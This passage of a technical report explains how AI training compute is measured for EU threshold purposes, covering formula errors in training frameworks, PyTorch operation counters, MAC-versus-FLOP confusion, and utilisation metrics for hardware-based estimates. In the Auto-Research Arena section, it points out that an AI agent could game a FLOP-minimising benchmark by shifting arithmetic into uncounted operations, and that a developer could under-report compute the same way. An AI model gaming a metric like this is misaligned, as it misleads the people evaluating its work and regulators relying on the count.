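BigScience's developers had a similar problem with the parameter count. Their first notes on the change to Megatron-DeepSpeed include a reminder that they still needed to fix it. An error in the count changes the compute calculated for each step by the same percentage.

A correct parameter count does not guarantee a correct formula. In a worked example based on the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, Epoch AI calculates a total of 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP. The calculation gives each attention block an input of 64 numbers per token, although the example describes a model that represents each token with 1,024. Using 1,024 raises the total to about 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP, a third more. The example's parameter count still matches the published 213 million because it also includes three separate vocabulary tables where the original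 model shares one, a second mistake that nearly offsets the first in the parameter count but not in the compute.

The number of tokens can be wrong too. Programs often pad texts with meaningless filler to make them the same length. NVIDIA's function counts this padding as tokens for most of the model, but uses the real lengths for attention where it has them. The chips do process the padding, so counting it isn't exactly a bug, but a developer that pads heavily will log more compute than one that trains on the same text without padding.

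Programs also save space by packing several short texts into one long sequence. Each token attends only to tokens in its own text, so the correct attention count depends on the sum of the squares of the texts' lengths. For eight texts of 1,000 tokens, that sum is 8 million. A formula that treats the pack as one text of 8,000 tokens uses 64 million and overstates attention eightfold. Megatron Bridge now records where each text begins and ends to avoid this error.

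Splitting a model between chips can cause the same work to be counted several times. In one common arrangement, the program runs a forward step separately for each chunk of the model, using the same data. Megatron Bridge updates the count only when it runs the first chunk, since otherwise a model in four chunks would get four times the correct total. Keeping the count can also slow training. According to NVIDIA, one way of filtering the text lengths slowed it by about 7%, because the program had to wait for the chips at every small batch.

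Errors in the assumed model structure can last a long time in widely used software. MaxText formerly calculated attention compute as if every token attended to all the others, including later ones, which doubled the attention term. If the shares of compute MaxText gives for attention refer to the corrected formula, the old one overstated total compute by about 10% for texts of 8,000 tokens and 90% for texts of 128,000. Later corrections covered sliding-window attention, in which each token attends to only a limited number of earlier tokens.

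Some other software still uses the older convention. NVIDIA's NeMo RL, a library for reinforcement learning, has a separate formula for each family of models. Its formula for OpenAI's GPT-3, in *Source code for nemo_rl.utils.flops_formulas*, adds L/(6d) for attention, twice the L/(12d) derived above. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical data and log different totals just because they used different frameworks.

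NeMo RL chooses its formula based on a model's configuration. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.utils.flops_tracker*, the library uses Hugging Face's default configuration for the model's name. If a developer has altered the architecture but kept the name, the count may be for the published version instead. As a safeguard, the library's general transformer formula stops with an error if the vocabulary size is missing.

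New architectures may need a new formula. Mamba layers, an alternative to attention, process text by keeping a running summary. In NeMo AutoModel, NVIDIA leaves part of this work uncounted because the model's configuration lacks a number the calculation needs. Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025), in *AERIS*, had to write their own formula for a weather model that treats each point on a global map as a token. In one version, attention works within windows of 60 × 60 points, or 3,600 tokens, while the whole map has 720 × 1,440 points, or about a million tokens. A formula that assumed attention across the whole map would overstate the work of attention by a factor of 288.

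The problem with adapters is less visible. Megatron Bridge uses a separate calculation for LoRA, but first checks that a file of packed training data exists. NVIDIA explains that a simple check would fail when the developer gives a folder or a file-name pattern instead of a single file, and would "silently disable" the LoRA calculation. The current code uses a more careful check. Without it, the reported compute could have depended on how a developer wrote the file path.

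In other cases the software leaves work out. Megatron Bridge returns zero for a model's image component if it can't find a configuration for one. Trainer shows a warning when it can't determine how many tokens a batch contains, and then doesn't count that batch's operations. One user saw this warning repeatedly while training on sets of three texts, and another advised ignoring it. That was reasonable for someone who only wanted a trained model, but if a developer relied on `total_flos` as its legal record, the total would have omitted the operations from every batch that triggered the warning.

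Since developers keep correcting these formulas, a logged total is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the software produced it. A developer that also saves the configuration, the parameter counts and the distribution of text lengths can recalculate the total when someone finds another error.

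## Counting operations while the program runs

An operation counter adds up the FLOP in each operation as the program performs it, so unlike the formulas in training frameworks, it doesn't need a description of the model. If a mixture-of-experts model uses only two of its experts for a token, or the backward pass stops early because the first layers are frozen, the counter records only the operations that took place. This avoids many of the errors caused by a wrong parameter count or an outdated formula for the whole model. But the counter still relies on a formula for each kind of operation, and some operations don't have one.

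### How FlopCounterMode works

PyTorch is a widely used library for building and training AI models. Hugging Face's Trainer and Megatron-LM both run on it. Developers can switch on PyTorch's built-in operation counter, FlopCounterMode, for a chosen part of the program, such as one training step.

PyTorch stores numbers in tensors, which are tables with any number of dimensions. When a program performs an operation on tensors, PyTorch passes it through a dispatcher, which selects the right code for the chip. FlopCounterMode intercepts operations at this point, according to PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode*, the reference page for version 2.14. For each operation, it does the following:

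1. It replaces each tensor with its shape, such as 8,192 rows by 4,096 columns. The short function that does this is near the top of Debian's *flop_counter.py*, a copy of the source code.
2. It looks for the operation in a registry of formulas.
3. If the registry has a formula, the counter applies it to the shapes. If not, PyTorch may be able to break the operation down into simpler ones that have formulas. Otherwise the counter adds zero.
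4. It adds the result to a running total, and to a subtotal for the part of the model that requested the operation.

The chip normally still performs the operation, but the counter takes no reading from it. PyTorch's *torch.utils* documentation (2023, last updated July 2026) describes the result as a theoretical count. The counter therefore gives the same total on a fast chip as on a slow one, and for 8-bit numbers as for 32-bit ones. This fits the Commission's rule that operations count equally at every precision.

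Suppose a layer multiplies 8,192 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of parameters. PyTorch counts a matrix multiplication by the same rule as MaxText, so the forward pass takes:

2 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 FLOP

The counter intercepts each of the two multiplications in the backward pass and adds another 2.7 × 10^11 FLOP each time. The total is 8.2 × 10^11, which matches the short formula's 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

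The counter has to be on during both the forward and backward passes. If the developer switches it off after the forward pass, it usually records only a third of the correct figure, though the fraction can be higher. In PyTorch's own example, a layer multiplies a 4 × 16 table of data by a 16 × 32 matrix, which takes 4,096 FLOP in the forward pass. The layer is the first in the model and its input is fixed data, so the program does not calculate how the error depends on that input. The full step therefore takes 8,192 FLOP, only twice the forward pass. FlopCounterMode counts this correctly without any adjustment, whereas multiplying the forward pass by three would give 12,288.

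### Activation recomputation

FlopCounterMode counts activation recomputation (also called activation checkpointing), because the repeated operations go through the dispatcher like any others. PyTorch's developers suggest using the counter to compare recomputation plans.

If the program repeats the whole forward pass, the layer above takes 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP instead of 8.2 × 10^11. This increase of a third exceeds the Commission's 30% margin. The Commission excludes recomputation, so counting it would make a model whose correct total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP appear to have used almost 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

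A developer can avoid this by switching recomputation off for the step it measures. If the step then needs more memory than the chip has, the developer can measure a smaller batch and scale the result up in proportion to the number of tokens.

### Operations without a formula

Many of the operations counted as zero would add little to the total. After a matrix multiplication, a model often applies a simple function to each number in the result. In the example layer, the result has about 34 million numbers, so a function that took one FLOP for each would add about 0.01% to the forward pass. The parameter update, which the short formula also ignores, would add little too.

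An omission can be serious when the missing operation is a large matrix multiplication. Developers often write their own kernels, which are programs that run directly on the chip, to speed up the most compute-intensive parts of a model. According to PyTorch, a custom operation or kernel needs either a registered formula or a way to break it down into known operations to be counted. If a custom kernel handled the experts in a mixture-of-experts model and had neither, the total could omit most of the model's operations.

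The developer writes the formula for a custom operation, so the accuracy of the count depends on that formula. In PyTorch's example, the operation doubles every number in a tensor and the formula returns the number of elements, so eight numbers count as 8 FLOP. The developer has to register the formula before creating the counter, because FlopCounterMode copies the registry at that point and ignores later additions.

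### Operations it overcounts

Attention is the main source of overcounting for language models. According to a comment in Google's *flop counter*, an older copy of the same source code, the built-in attention formula does not account for causal attention, in which each token attends only to earlier ones. The formula therefore doubles the attention term, as MaxText's old formula did. PyTorch's documentation still describes its built-in attention formulas as upper bounds when a model masks some pairs of tokens.

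For a model with Llama 3.1 405B's width of 16,384, doubling the term raises the total by about 4% with texts of 8,000 tokens and by 40% with texts of 131,000 tokens.

The counter also overstates the compute used for attention when texts are packed together, because a packed sequence has the same shape as one long text. It also counts operations on parameters that are set to zero, even if the chip skips them.

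### Triton kernels and compiled models

Triton is a programming language for writing GPU kernels. The *FlopCounterMode* documentation for PyTorch's development version warns that, by default, FlopCounterMode counts a Triton kernel without executing it, whether or not the developer has registered a formula. The memory meant for the kernel's result therefore keeps whatever numbers it held before.

The count for that step may be correct, but later layers would work with meaningless numbers, and the measurement could damage the model if the developer let the program update the parameters at the end of the step. The `skip_unsupported` option makes the kernels run. It also affects higher-order operators, which take other pieces of the program as inputs. Without the option, the program fails if it reaches one that has no formula. With it, the program continues and shows a warning, but the counter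 leaves out all the operations inside that operator. The developer can then ask for a list of what the counter left out.

Neither the option nor the warning appears on the reference page for version 2.14, which PyTorch (2026) released on 2 September, but this version may still not execute the kernels. A developer can check by running the same step with the counter on and off and comparing the results.

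Developers who never write a Triton kernel may still be using them through `torch.compile`, which many use to speed up training. It analyses a model and generates faster code for it. AMD's documentation, *Triton kernel performance model in TraceLens*, explains that this compilation fuses groups of ordinary operations into Triton kernels. PyTorch cautions that operations may appear differently to the counter when a model is compiled, so measuring the uncompiled model is safer. The formulas use only shapes, so the slower version gives the right count as long as it processes the same data in the same way.

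### Whether the counter can stay on

PyTorch advises using FlopCounterMode for "a few representative iterations" instead of a long run if the extra time or memory matters, but gives no estimate of the extra time. *FLOPpy*, by Scala, Mandarino and colleagues, describes a counter published in July 2026 that intercepts PyTorch operations in the same way. It slowed the neural networks in their tests by 38% to 171%. GPT-2, a small language model, took 8.4 seconds instead of 3.5.

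Most of the delay comes from passing each operation through Python, which is slow compared with the chip. The delay per operation should be roughly constant, so a model with larger matrices should slow down less. The results are consistent with this, since a mixture-of-experts model much larger than GPT-2 slowed by 56%. Even that would be a very large slowdown for a run that occupies thousands of chips for months.

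A developer can instead switch the counter on occasionally. If a counted step takes 2.4 times as long as usual, as with GPT-2, counting one step in a thousand lengthens the run by about 0.14%. This works for a live run only if the counter doesn't change the training, so a developer with Triton kernels would do better to measure a separate copy of the model.

### From one step to a whole run

In a large run, each device usually runs its own copy of the training program, and a counter in one copy records only that device's share of the work. The simplest way to get a total is to count the operations in one step on one device, then multiply by the number of devices and the number of steps. If the counter records 4 × 10^14 FLOP for one step, and the run uses 1,000 GPUs for 500,000 steps, the total is 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

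This assumes that every step and every device does the same amount of work, but developers often start with small batches and enlarge them later. If the first 100,000 steps in this example used batches of half the size, the correct total would be 1.8 × 10^23, and the estimate would be 11% too high. If the developer had measured one of the early steps instead, the estimate would be 1 × 10^23, which is 44% too low.

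Text length causes a similar problem. Llama 3.1 405B used about 60% more operations per token on its longest training texts than on its usual ones, so a count from a step on the usual texts would be too low for steps on the longest ones. In reinforcement learning, lengths can change at every step because the model generates the text it trains on.

Devices can also do unequal shares of the work. Suppose a developer splits a model's layers evenly between four GPUs, so that each holds 1.75 billion parameters, and the last GPU also holds a matrix of 0.5 billion parameters that scores possible next tokens. Together, the GPUs do the work of 7.5 billion parameters. Measuring the last GPU and multiplying by four gives a total of 9 billion, which is 20% too high. Doing the same with any other GPU gives 7 billion, which is about 7% too low.

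To fix this, the developer can count the operations in a step on each kind of device, for each combination of batch size and text length, and log how many steps used each combination. If the work varies at every step, the developer needs either a record of the text lengths and a formula for calculating operations from them, or a counter that runs often enough to give a reliable average.

### Counting a multiply-add as one operation

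A multiply-accumulate (MAC) counts as two FLOP, a multiplication and the addition that follows it. Some counters report MACs but label them FLOP, so their totals are half what they should be.

An early version of PyTorch's own counter had this error. The forum post that announced the counter, *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with \_\_torch\_dispatch\_\_)*, included 130 lines of code that could count both the forward and backward passes. Another user replied that the code seemed to count MACs. Doubling the result made it agree with the counter in XLA, a compiler for AI programs.

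The error can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. A developer that trained a model with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP but counted MACs would report 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. Developers can test a counter by multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, which should give 2 billion FLOP. If the counter gives 1 billion, it is counting MACs. The error may also show up in model FLOP utilisation, since a run that reaches 40% of the peak would appear to reach 20%.

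### Other counters

PyTorch can also count operations with its profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. The profiler records a trace, a log of each operation and when it ran. If the developer turns on the `with_flops` option, the profiler also estimates the FLOP for some of these operations.

According to a PyTorch forum post, *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True*, the official description says that the profiler's `with_flops` option covers matrix multiplication and two-dimensional convolution, a common operation in image models. The user tested 12 operations on 1,000 × 1,000 tensors in version 2.5.1. The profiler correctly counted 2 billion FLOP for matrix multiplication, and also counted 1 million each for element-by-element addition and multiplication. It gave zero for the other nine, including division, square root and exponential. The gaps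 in this test are minor for training compute, because the nine operations would add less than 0.5% to the total if each took one FLOP per number.

The table compares these two counters with four others. DeepSpeed is a library for training large models, and fvcore is a library from Meta. XLA compiles programs written in JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch, and runs them on AI chips such as Google's TPUs.

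| Counter | How it counts | Work it covers | Main risk of error | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlopCounterMode | Intercepts operations and applies formulas to their shapes | Forward and backward passes | Zero for custom kernels without a formula | PyTorch |
| `with_flops` | Applies formulas to some operations while recording a trace | Forward and backward passes | Zero for operations outside a limited set, including custom kernels | PyTorch |
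| DeepSpeed Flops Profiler | Applies formulas to the model's layers | Forward and backward passes | Omits the loss calculation and parameter updates | DeepSpeed project |
| fvcore | Applies formulas to the model's layers | Forward pass only | Reports MACs, half the number of FLOP | Meta |
| XLA | Attaches FLOP figures to events in a trace | Operations in the compiled program | Figures already cover all chips, so multiplying by the number of chips overcounts | OpenXLA project |
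| FLOPpy | Intercepts operations and also reads their precision | Both passes, loss calculation and parameter updates | Very rough formulas for some operations | Italian researchers; version 0.1.1 |

The entries for DeepSpeed and fvcore rely on Scala and colleagues, who were arguing for their own program. They also criticise PyTorch's profiler, saying that tracing a long run with it takes too much time and memory.

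### One model, several counters

Scala and colleagues also ran six counters on ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network whose forward pass in theory takes about 3.6 billion FLOP per image. Five of them, including PyTorch's profiler and FLOPpy, gave between 3.63 and 3.65 billion. The sixth, fvcore, gave 1.82 billion because it counts MACs.

The paper reports errors of −83% for fvcore and about −66% for FLOPpy's other competitors. These figures come from comparing a forward pass with a complete training step, which takes about three times as much computation. The researchers ran PyTorch's profiler on the forward pass alone, although they list it in their feature table as covering the backward pass too. The test therefore shows how far off a developer would be if they mistook a forward-pass count for a training count, but it doesn't show that the other counters are inaccurate at what they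 measure.

FLOPpy reported 11.02 billion FLOP for a complete training step, about 2% above the theoretical 10.8 billion. With 32 images in the batch, the difference fell to 0.9%, because the parameter update makes up a smaller share of the work in a larger batch. The theoretical figure is three times the FLOP of the forward pass, so a close match shows only that two calculations agree.

The comparison did not include FlopCounterMode, DeepSpeed or XLA. ResNet-18 is also an easy case, since it has no attention and needs no custom kernels. Counters treat attention differently, so their counts are more likely to differ for a large language model with long texts.

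FLOPpy covers more kinds of operation than the others, but some of its formulas are crude. For recurrent networks, an older design for processing text, it counts 8 FLOP for each number in the input. The actual count also depends on the network's width, so a wide network could use far more. FLOPpy also counts one FLOP for each number retrieved in an embedding lookup, although lookups involve no arithmetic.

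Its most unusual feature is that it records precision. It multiplies the FLOP in each operation by the number of bits used to store each value and reports the result as bit-operations. In a test with DistilGPT-2, a small language model, switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cut bit-operations by 55% but increased FLOP by 21%, because the program had to convert numbers between formats. A provider can't use the lower figure under the Commission's rule, but precision is still worth recording because a hardware-based estimate has to use the hardware's peak speed at that precision.

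### How researchers have used counters in 2026

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of performance records for language models. Contributors supply a trace, a description of the model and hardware, and the scripts that started the program. On TPUs, XLA writes FLOP figures into the trace, and the benchmark's software adds them up. GPU traces have no equivalent field, so the software calculates an architecture-based count from the description of the model and takes only the time from the trace.

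The formula for GPUs is close to the one derived earlier from parameters and text length, but its attention term is twice as large because it does not account for causal attention. To calculate speed, the software divides the FLOP by the duration of the whole step for GPUs, but by only the time the chips spent on events that have FLOP figures for TPUs. A chip that computed at full speed for half of each step and waited for the other half would have a utilisation of 50% by the GPU method and 100% by the TPU method. A developer that used both kinds of chip could not safely add these speeds together.

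Recording the traces slowed training by 0.22% on average over six steps in a test on two GPUs with a model of 1.88 billion parameters. This was smaller than the normal variation between steps, but the test was far too small to show how much tracing would slow a run on thousands of chips. CCL-Bench asks for only five or more training steps after a warm-up. Unlike a running total, a saved trace allows Ding and colleagues to recalculate the results if someone finds an error in one of CCL-Bench's tools.

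Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used PyTorch's profiler for a much larger measurement in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. Their model, MatRIS-MoE, predicts the energy of groups of atoms and the forces between them. They counted 2.97 × 10^21 FLOP across 1,000 training steps for a version with 11.5 billion parameters, and 1.77 × 10^21 for one with 2.47 billion. The paper gives these totals in "EFLOPs" and its speeds in "EFLOPS", with a capital S.

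The short formula would not work for this model. To learn forces, the program runs a forward pass, a backward pass to calculate the forces, another backward pass through that calculation, and a final one for the energy. The groups of atoms also vary in size, so the researchers distribute them to even out the work between devices. Measuring 1,000 steps averages over much of this variation. However, the researchers wrote faster kernels for four important operations, including attention. The profiler counts only certain operations, so the totals would be too low if it ran with those kernels and had no formulas for them, a problem the paper does not discuss.

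In *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems that carry out research, AI agents improve a program that trains a small language model. Most of the tasks that concern training limit the program's operation count to 239.1 million FLOP per token. In one task, the agents have to make the count as low as possible while keeping the model's quality above a set level.

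The benchmark's software counts the FLOP in the forward and backward passes of the uncompiled model, using registered formulas for the operations that ran. The count includes matrix multiplication, convolution and attention, but leaves out parameter updates, normalisation and operations on individual numbers. The original program has 50.3 million parameters, so the short formula would give 302 million FLOP per token, about a quarter more than the counter's 239 million. The two figures probably differ because many of the parameters are in embedding tables.

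The best result in that task was 52 million FLOP per token. Chen and colleagues require each program to pass correctness checks, but counting some operations as zero still creates an incentive to use them. An agent could lower its score by moving arithmetic into an operation the counter has no formula for, even if the chip did just as much work. A developer close to a legal threshold could lower its count the same way by leaving a custom kernel unregistered.

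## Recording chip hours, utilisation and energy

A hardware-based estimate starts from the chips instead of the program's operations. A custom kernel that an operation counter misses still takes up chip time, so this method includes it. The European Commission's guidelines give the formula as:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reached. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

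The Commission's example of a model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s shows how much the compute estimate depends on U. GPU-hours already combine N and L, so the chips ran for 370,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. At a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, they could have performed at most 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Value used for U | Total |
|---|---|
| 50%, the Commission's assumption | 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
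| 38% | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 98%, a reading from the monitoring tool nvidia-smi, mistaken for the share of peak speed | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The Commission gives the first total as 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For a run 12 times larger, the first total would be 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, and the mistaken total would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above it. According to Erben and colleagues, language models typically train at between 20% and 60% of peak speed, so a compute estimate based only on chip hours could vary threefold.

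Averages can also cause errors when a developer uses several kinds of chip. The Commission suggests using an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each kind. Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 A100s at 50% utilisation and 1,000 H100s at 35%. Multiplying the average peak speed by the average utilisation gives a total 10% too high, because the faster chips had the lower utilisation. Calculating the total for each kind of chip separately avoids this error.

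### Chips and time

Large clusters use a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines. Slurm, a common scheduler, can keep a database of each job's start time, end time and reserved resources, including GPUs if the administrator has set it up to track them. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, stores the number of GPUs each program requested but does not keep a lasting history, so the developer needs a separate monitoring system to save this information.

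A developer that rents chips also has the cloud provider's bills, which usually list hours per machine. A machine for AI training often has eight GPUs, so reading machine-hours as GPU-hours would understate the total by a factor of eight.

Schedulers and bills record how long a developer reserved chips, whether or not the chips were working. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours, but trains for 600,000 of them, at 40% utilisation. The correct total is 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Applying the 40% to all the billed hours gives 1.0 × 10^24, which is 20% too high. The developer can use either number of hours, as long as the utilisation is an average over the same hours.

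Chip hours are harder to count when jobs share a chip. Administrators can divide some NVIDIA GPUs into as many as seven parts, and a scheduler may list each part as a device. In an example from *Profiling*, a page of NVIDIA's documentation for its monitoring software, each of two parts has 42 of the chip's 108 processing units, so an hour on one part is about 0.4 GPU-hours. The software can report activity for each part. When several programs share an undivided chip, however, Erben and colleagues note that developers can't measure each program's utilisation separately. They think such sharing is rare in the largest training runs, which need most of each chip's memory.

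The same study estimates that some hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. During the training of Llama 3, a GPU failed about every three hours, which reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%. But failures make the logs long and untidy, so the study suggests that, instead of a log for every GPU, regulators accept the average number of GPUs taking part, the average utilisation and the total running time. A developer would still need to keep the detailed logs to show how it calculated those figures.

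### Different measures called utilisation

Engineers use the word "utilisation" for several quantities, and only some of them are a share of peak speed.

The most familiar utilisation figure comes from nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that NVIDIA supplies with its GPUs. It reads the figure from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which other programs can also use. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* page defines the figure as the percentage of time in which one or more kernels were running, so a kernel that used a small part of the chip would give the same percentage as one that used all of it. PyTorch also has a utilisation function, which returns the same figure as nvidia-smi, according to PyTorch's *torch.cuda.utilization* page.

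NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a monitoring program for clusters, gives more detail than nvidia-smi. A GPU has many processing units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). DCGM's "SM activity" is the share of time in which an SM had work assigned to it, averaged over all the SMs. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a paper by university researchers, compared SM activity with the nvidia-smi figure by running an endless loop on different numbers of an A100's 108 SMs. It found that nvidia-smi often misrepresented how much of the chip was in use, and the researchers adopted SM activity for their cluster. By NVIDIA's definitions, a loop on a single SM would give 100% in nvidia-smi and less than 1% in SM activity.

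SM activity still doesn't measure arithmetic, because NVIDIA counts an SM as active while it waits for data from memory. DCGM reports tensor activity, which comes closer. This is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices, were active.

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is the number of operations the chips performed per second, divided by their peak speed. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, so it leaves out activation recomputation. If a program recomputes the whole forward pass, which adds a third to the operations, an HFU of 50% corresponds to an MFU of about 38%. In the example of 370,000 GPU-hours, the total is 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP using HFU and 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP using MFU.

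| Figure | What it measures | Includes recomputation? | Suitable as U under the Commission's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nvidia-smi utilisation | Share of time in which any kernel ran | Yes | No |
| SM activity | Average share of time in which SMs had work, including waiting | Yes | No |
| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which tensor cores were active | Yes | Only after correcting for clock speed and recomputation |
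| HFU | All operations performed, as a share of peak speed | Yes | Only after removing recomputation |
| MFU | Operations the model requires, as a share of peak speed | No | Yes |

The European Commission calls U "GPU utilisation" without specifying which measure of utilisation it means. MFU fits the Commission's rule best because the rule excludes recomputation from the total.

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, show that nvidia-smi utilisation can be much higher than MFU. They trained small language models on six types of GPU, one chip at a time, with batches of 1 to 128 texts. On the NVIDIA chips, nvidia-smi utilisation was 40–55% with one text per batch, while MFU was around 1%. With the largest batches, nvidia-smi utilisation levelled off near 90%, while MFU reached 28–44%.

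### MFU and the architecture-based count

Developers usually calculate MFU from the speed of training:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

The FLOP-per-token figure comes from a formula or an operation counter. If a developer puts this MFU into C = N · L · H · U, the number of chips and the peak speed cancel out. The result is an architecture-based count, as with MaxText's logged speeds, so any error in the model's formula also affects the hardware-based estimate, which is meant to be separate.

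To get an independent estimate, the developer has to take utilisation from the chips' own counters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of doing this at NVIDIA. The method combines tensor activity with the chip's clock speed, because peak speed is calculated for a particular clock speed and chips often run slower. Tensor activity alone may not be enough. In a test in NVIDIA's documentation, an A100 performing matrix multiplications reached about 253 trillion FLOP/s with tensor activity of about 93%. Multiplying 93% by the peak of 312 trillion gives 290 trillion, which is 15% too high. A reduced clock speed would explain the difference.

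Pedersen and colleagues also correct for the way chips divide matrices into fixed-size blocks called tiles. When a matrix doesn't fill its last tiles, the tensor cores process the empty space too. After this correction, their figure was within two percentage points of MFU in controlled tests of matrix multiplication. For a run at 40% MFU, a two-point error would put the total off by 5%.

Agreement was weaker in real training. Across 608 production jobs at NVIDIA, the correlation between the new figure and the MFU that the training software reported was 0.78. The two figures therefore tended to rise and fall together, but one could still have been consistently higher than the other. Some of the disagreement came from the software. The comparison exposed two errors in how training frameworks calculated FLOP, which a developer could not have detected from MFU alone.

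### What the monitoring software misses

NVIDIA's DCGM reports its activity figures once a second by default, and at most ten times a second. Each figure is an average over the interval, so DCGM can't identify which kernel was responsible for the activity. If an engineer pauses DCGM to use a more detailed profiling tool, DCGM records blanks for every GPU it monitors on that machine. A developer that treats the blanks as zeros will underestimate utilisation.

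Some GPUs, mainly those of the A100's generation and older, can't read every counter at once. On these, DCGM switches between groups of counters and estimates each average from samples. If the user requests readings too often, some come back as zero even though the chip was working. Run:ai, NVIDIA's platform for managing clusters, records these metrics only if administrators enable them, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*.

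Since 2022, NVML has offered similar figures for the H100 and later chips through an interface called GPM. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, tested it on a university cluster with 208 H100s. GPM uses counters that add up activity continuously, so it doesn't miss short bursts of work between readings. Over four weeks, SM activity from GPM correlated with the chips' power consumption at 0.95, compared with 0.79 for nvidia-smi utilisation.

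They also noticed that SM activity was sometimes higher than the share of time in which any kernel ran, which should be impossible. This happens because GPM measures SM activity as a share of clock cycles, and an idle chip slows its clock. Suppose an H100 runs at 1,980 MHz for half an hour with every SM active, then idles at 345 MHz for another half hour. The first half hour contains 85% of the clock cycles, so average SM activity is 85%, although the chip was busy only half the time. Tensor activity appears to have the same problem. To correct it, a developer can multiply the activity by the average clock speed and divide by the clock speed that the datasheet's peak assumes.

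Wassermann and colleagues compared GPM with Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's detailed profiler, using a chemistry program and several supercomputer benchmarks. GPM's raw figures for SM activity differed from the profiler's by 28 percentage points on average, and the corrected figures differed by about 2. Their correction also removes the time between kernels, so the corrected figure describes only the time while a kernel was running, but a compute total needs the average over the whole period, including idle time.

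### AMD chips and Google's TPUs

AMD's equivalent of nvidia-smi is rocm-smi, part of its ROCm software. The utilisation figure from rocm-smi can be even less informative than the one from nvidia-smi. Enskat and Wiesner found that on AMD's MI210 it stayed at 100% for every batch size, because the underlying counter registers only whether the chip is active. A developer that used this figure as U would report the chips' peak speed as their actual speed. AMD's profiling tools can measure the activity of its matrix cores, which correspond to NVIDIA's tensor cores.

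For TPUs, Google Cloud's monitoring service reports a "duty cycle", the share of time in which the chip was processing, and a separate figure for TensorCore use. The duty cycle resembles the nvidia-smi figure and isn't suitable as U. MFU is defined the same way on every chip, so it is easier to use when a developer trains on several makes of chip.

### Choosing the right peak speed

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet, which lists several values. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 gives 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but this assumes that half the parameters are zero in a pattern the chip can skip. The peak for ordinary training is half that, 989 trillion. If a developer calculates MFU with the lower figure and then uses the higher one to calculate total compute, the total is twice what it should be. If the developer uses the same wrong peak in both calculations, the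 error cancels out and the total is still correct.

The name of the chip isn't always enough to identify its peak. The SXM version of the H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, while the PCIe version has a peak of about 756 trillion. A developer that used the SXM figure for PCIe chips could overstate its compute by 31%.

Peak speed also depends on precision. Much of today's training mixes 16-bit or 8-bit matrix multiplications with 32-bit operations on individual numbers. Erben and colleagues consider the 32-bit operations too few to matter and use the peak for matrix multiplication. The problem is harder when the matrix multiplications themselves use different precisions. Suppose an H100's tensor cores are active for 40% of a run, half of that at 16 bits and half at 8 bits, where the peak is about twice as high. The average speed is:

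0.2 × 989 + 0.2 × 1,979 ≈ 594 trillion FLOP/s

Applying the 16-bit peak to all the activity gives 396 trillion, a third too low, and applying the 8-bit peak gives 792 trillion, a third too high. The developer therefore needs to know how long the chip spent on each precision. When different jobs share a chip and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest number format. They would rather risk overstating the total than miss a model that should be subject to the rules.

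### The case for a hardware-based record

Erben and colleagues recommend hardware-based measurement as the main method for regulation. They argue that it is simple and works for any training technique. When a program like AlphaGo Zero performs a long search before each training step, chip hours include the search automatically. The developer also doesn't have to disclose the model's architecture or the size of its dataset. Cloud providers could help confirm the number of chips and hours.

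The argument about secrecy is weaker than it seems, because a regulator can check chip hours without knowing the architecture but can't check an MFU figure without knowing the FLOP per token, which depends on the architecture. Utilisation measured with the chips' counters would avoid this problem, but it includes recomputation and needs the corrections described above.

The main drawback of chip hours is that they don't show what the operations were for. Erben and colleagues warn that if a law counts some techniques and exempts others, a developer might have to run them on separate chips, which could slow down training because the chips would have to exchange more data. They therefore advise lawmakers not to exempt particular techniques. The Commission did exempt several, including recomputation and evaluations. Scheduler records let a developer subtract an evaluation that ran as its own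 job, but not one that ran inside a training job.

The method also covers only chips that the developer controls or rents. A developer that buys synthetic data from another company, or generates it through that company's online service, has no logs for the chips used and has to estimate the compute another way.

### Energy trackers

An energy tracker is a program that estimates how much electricity a computation uses. Developers mostly use trackers to estimate carbon emissions, but they can also use the electricity estimate to fill in the energy entry in the EU's technical documentation and as a rough check on the amount of compute used.

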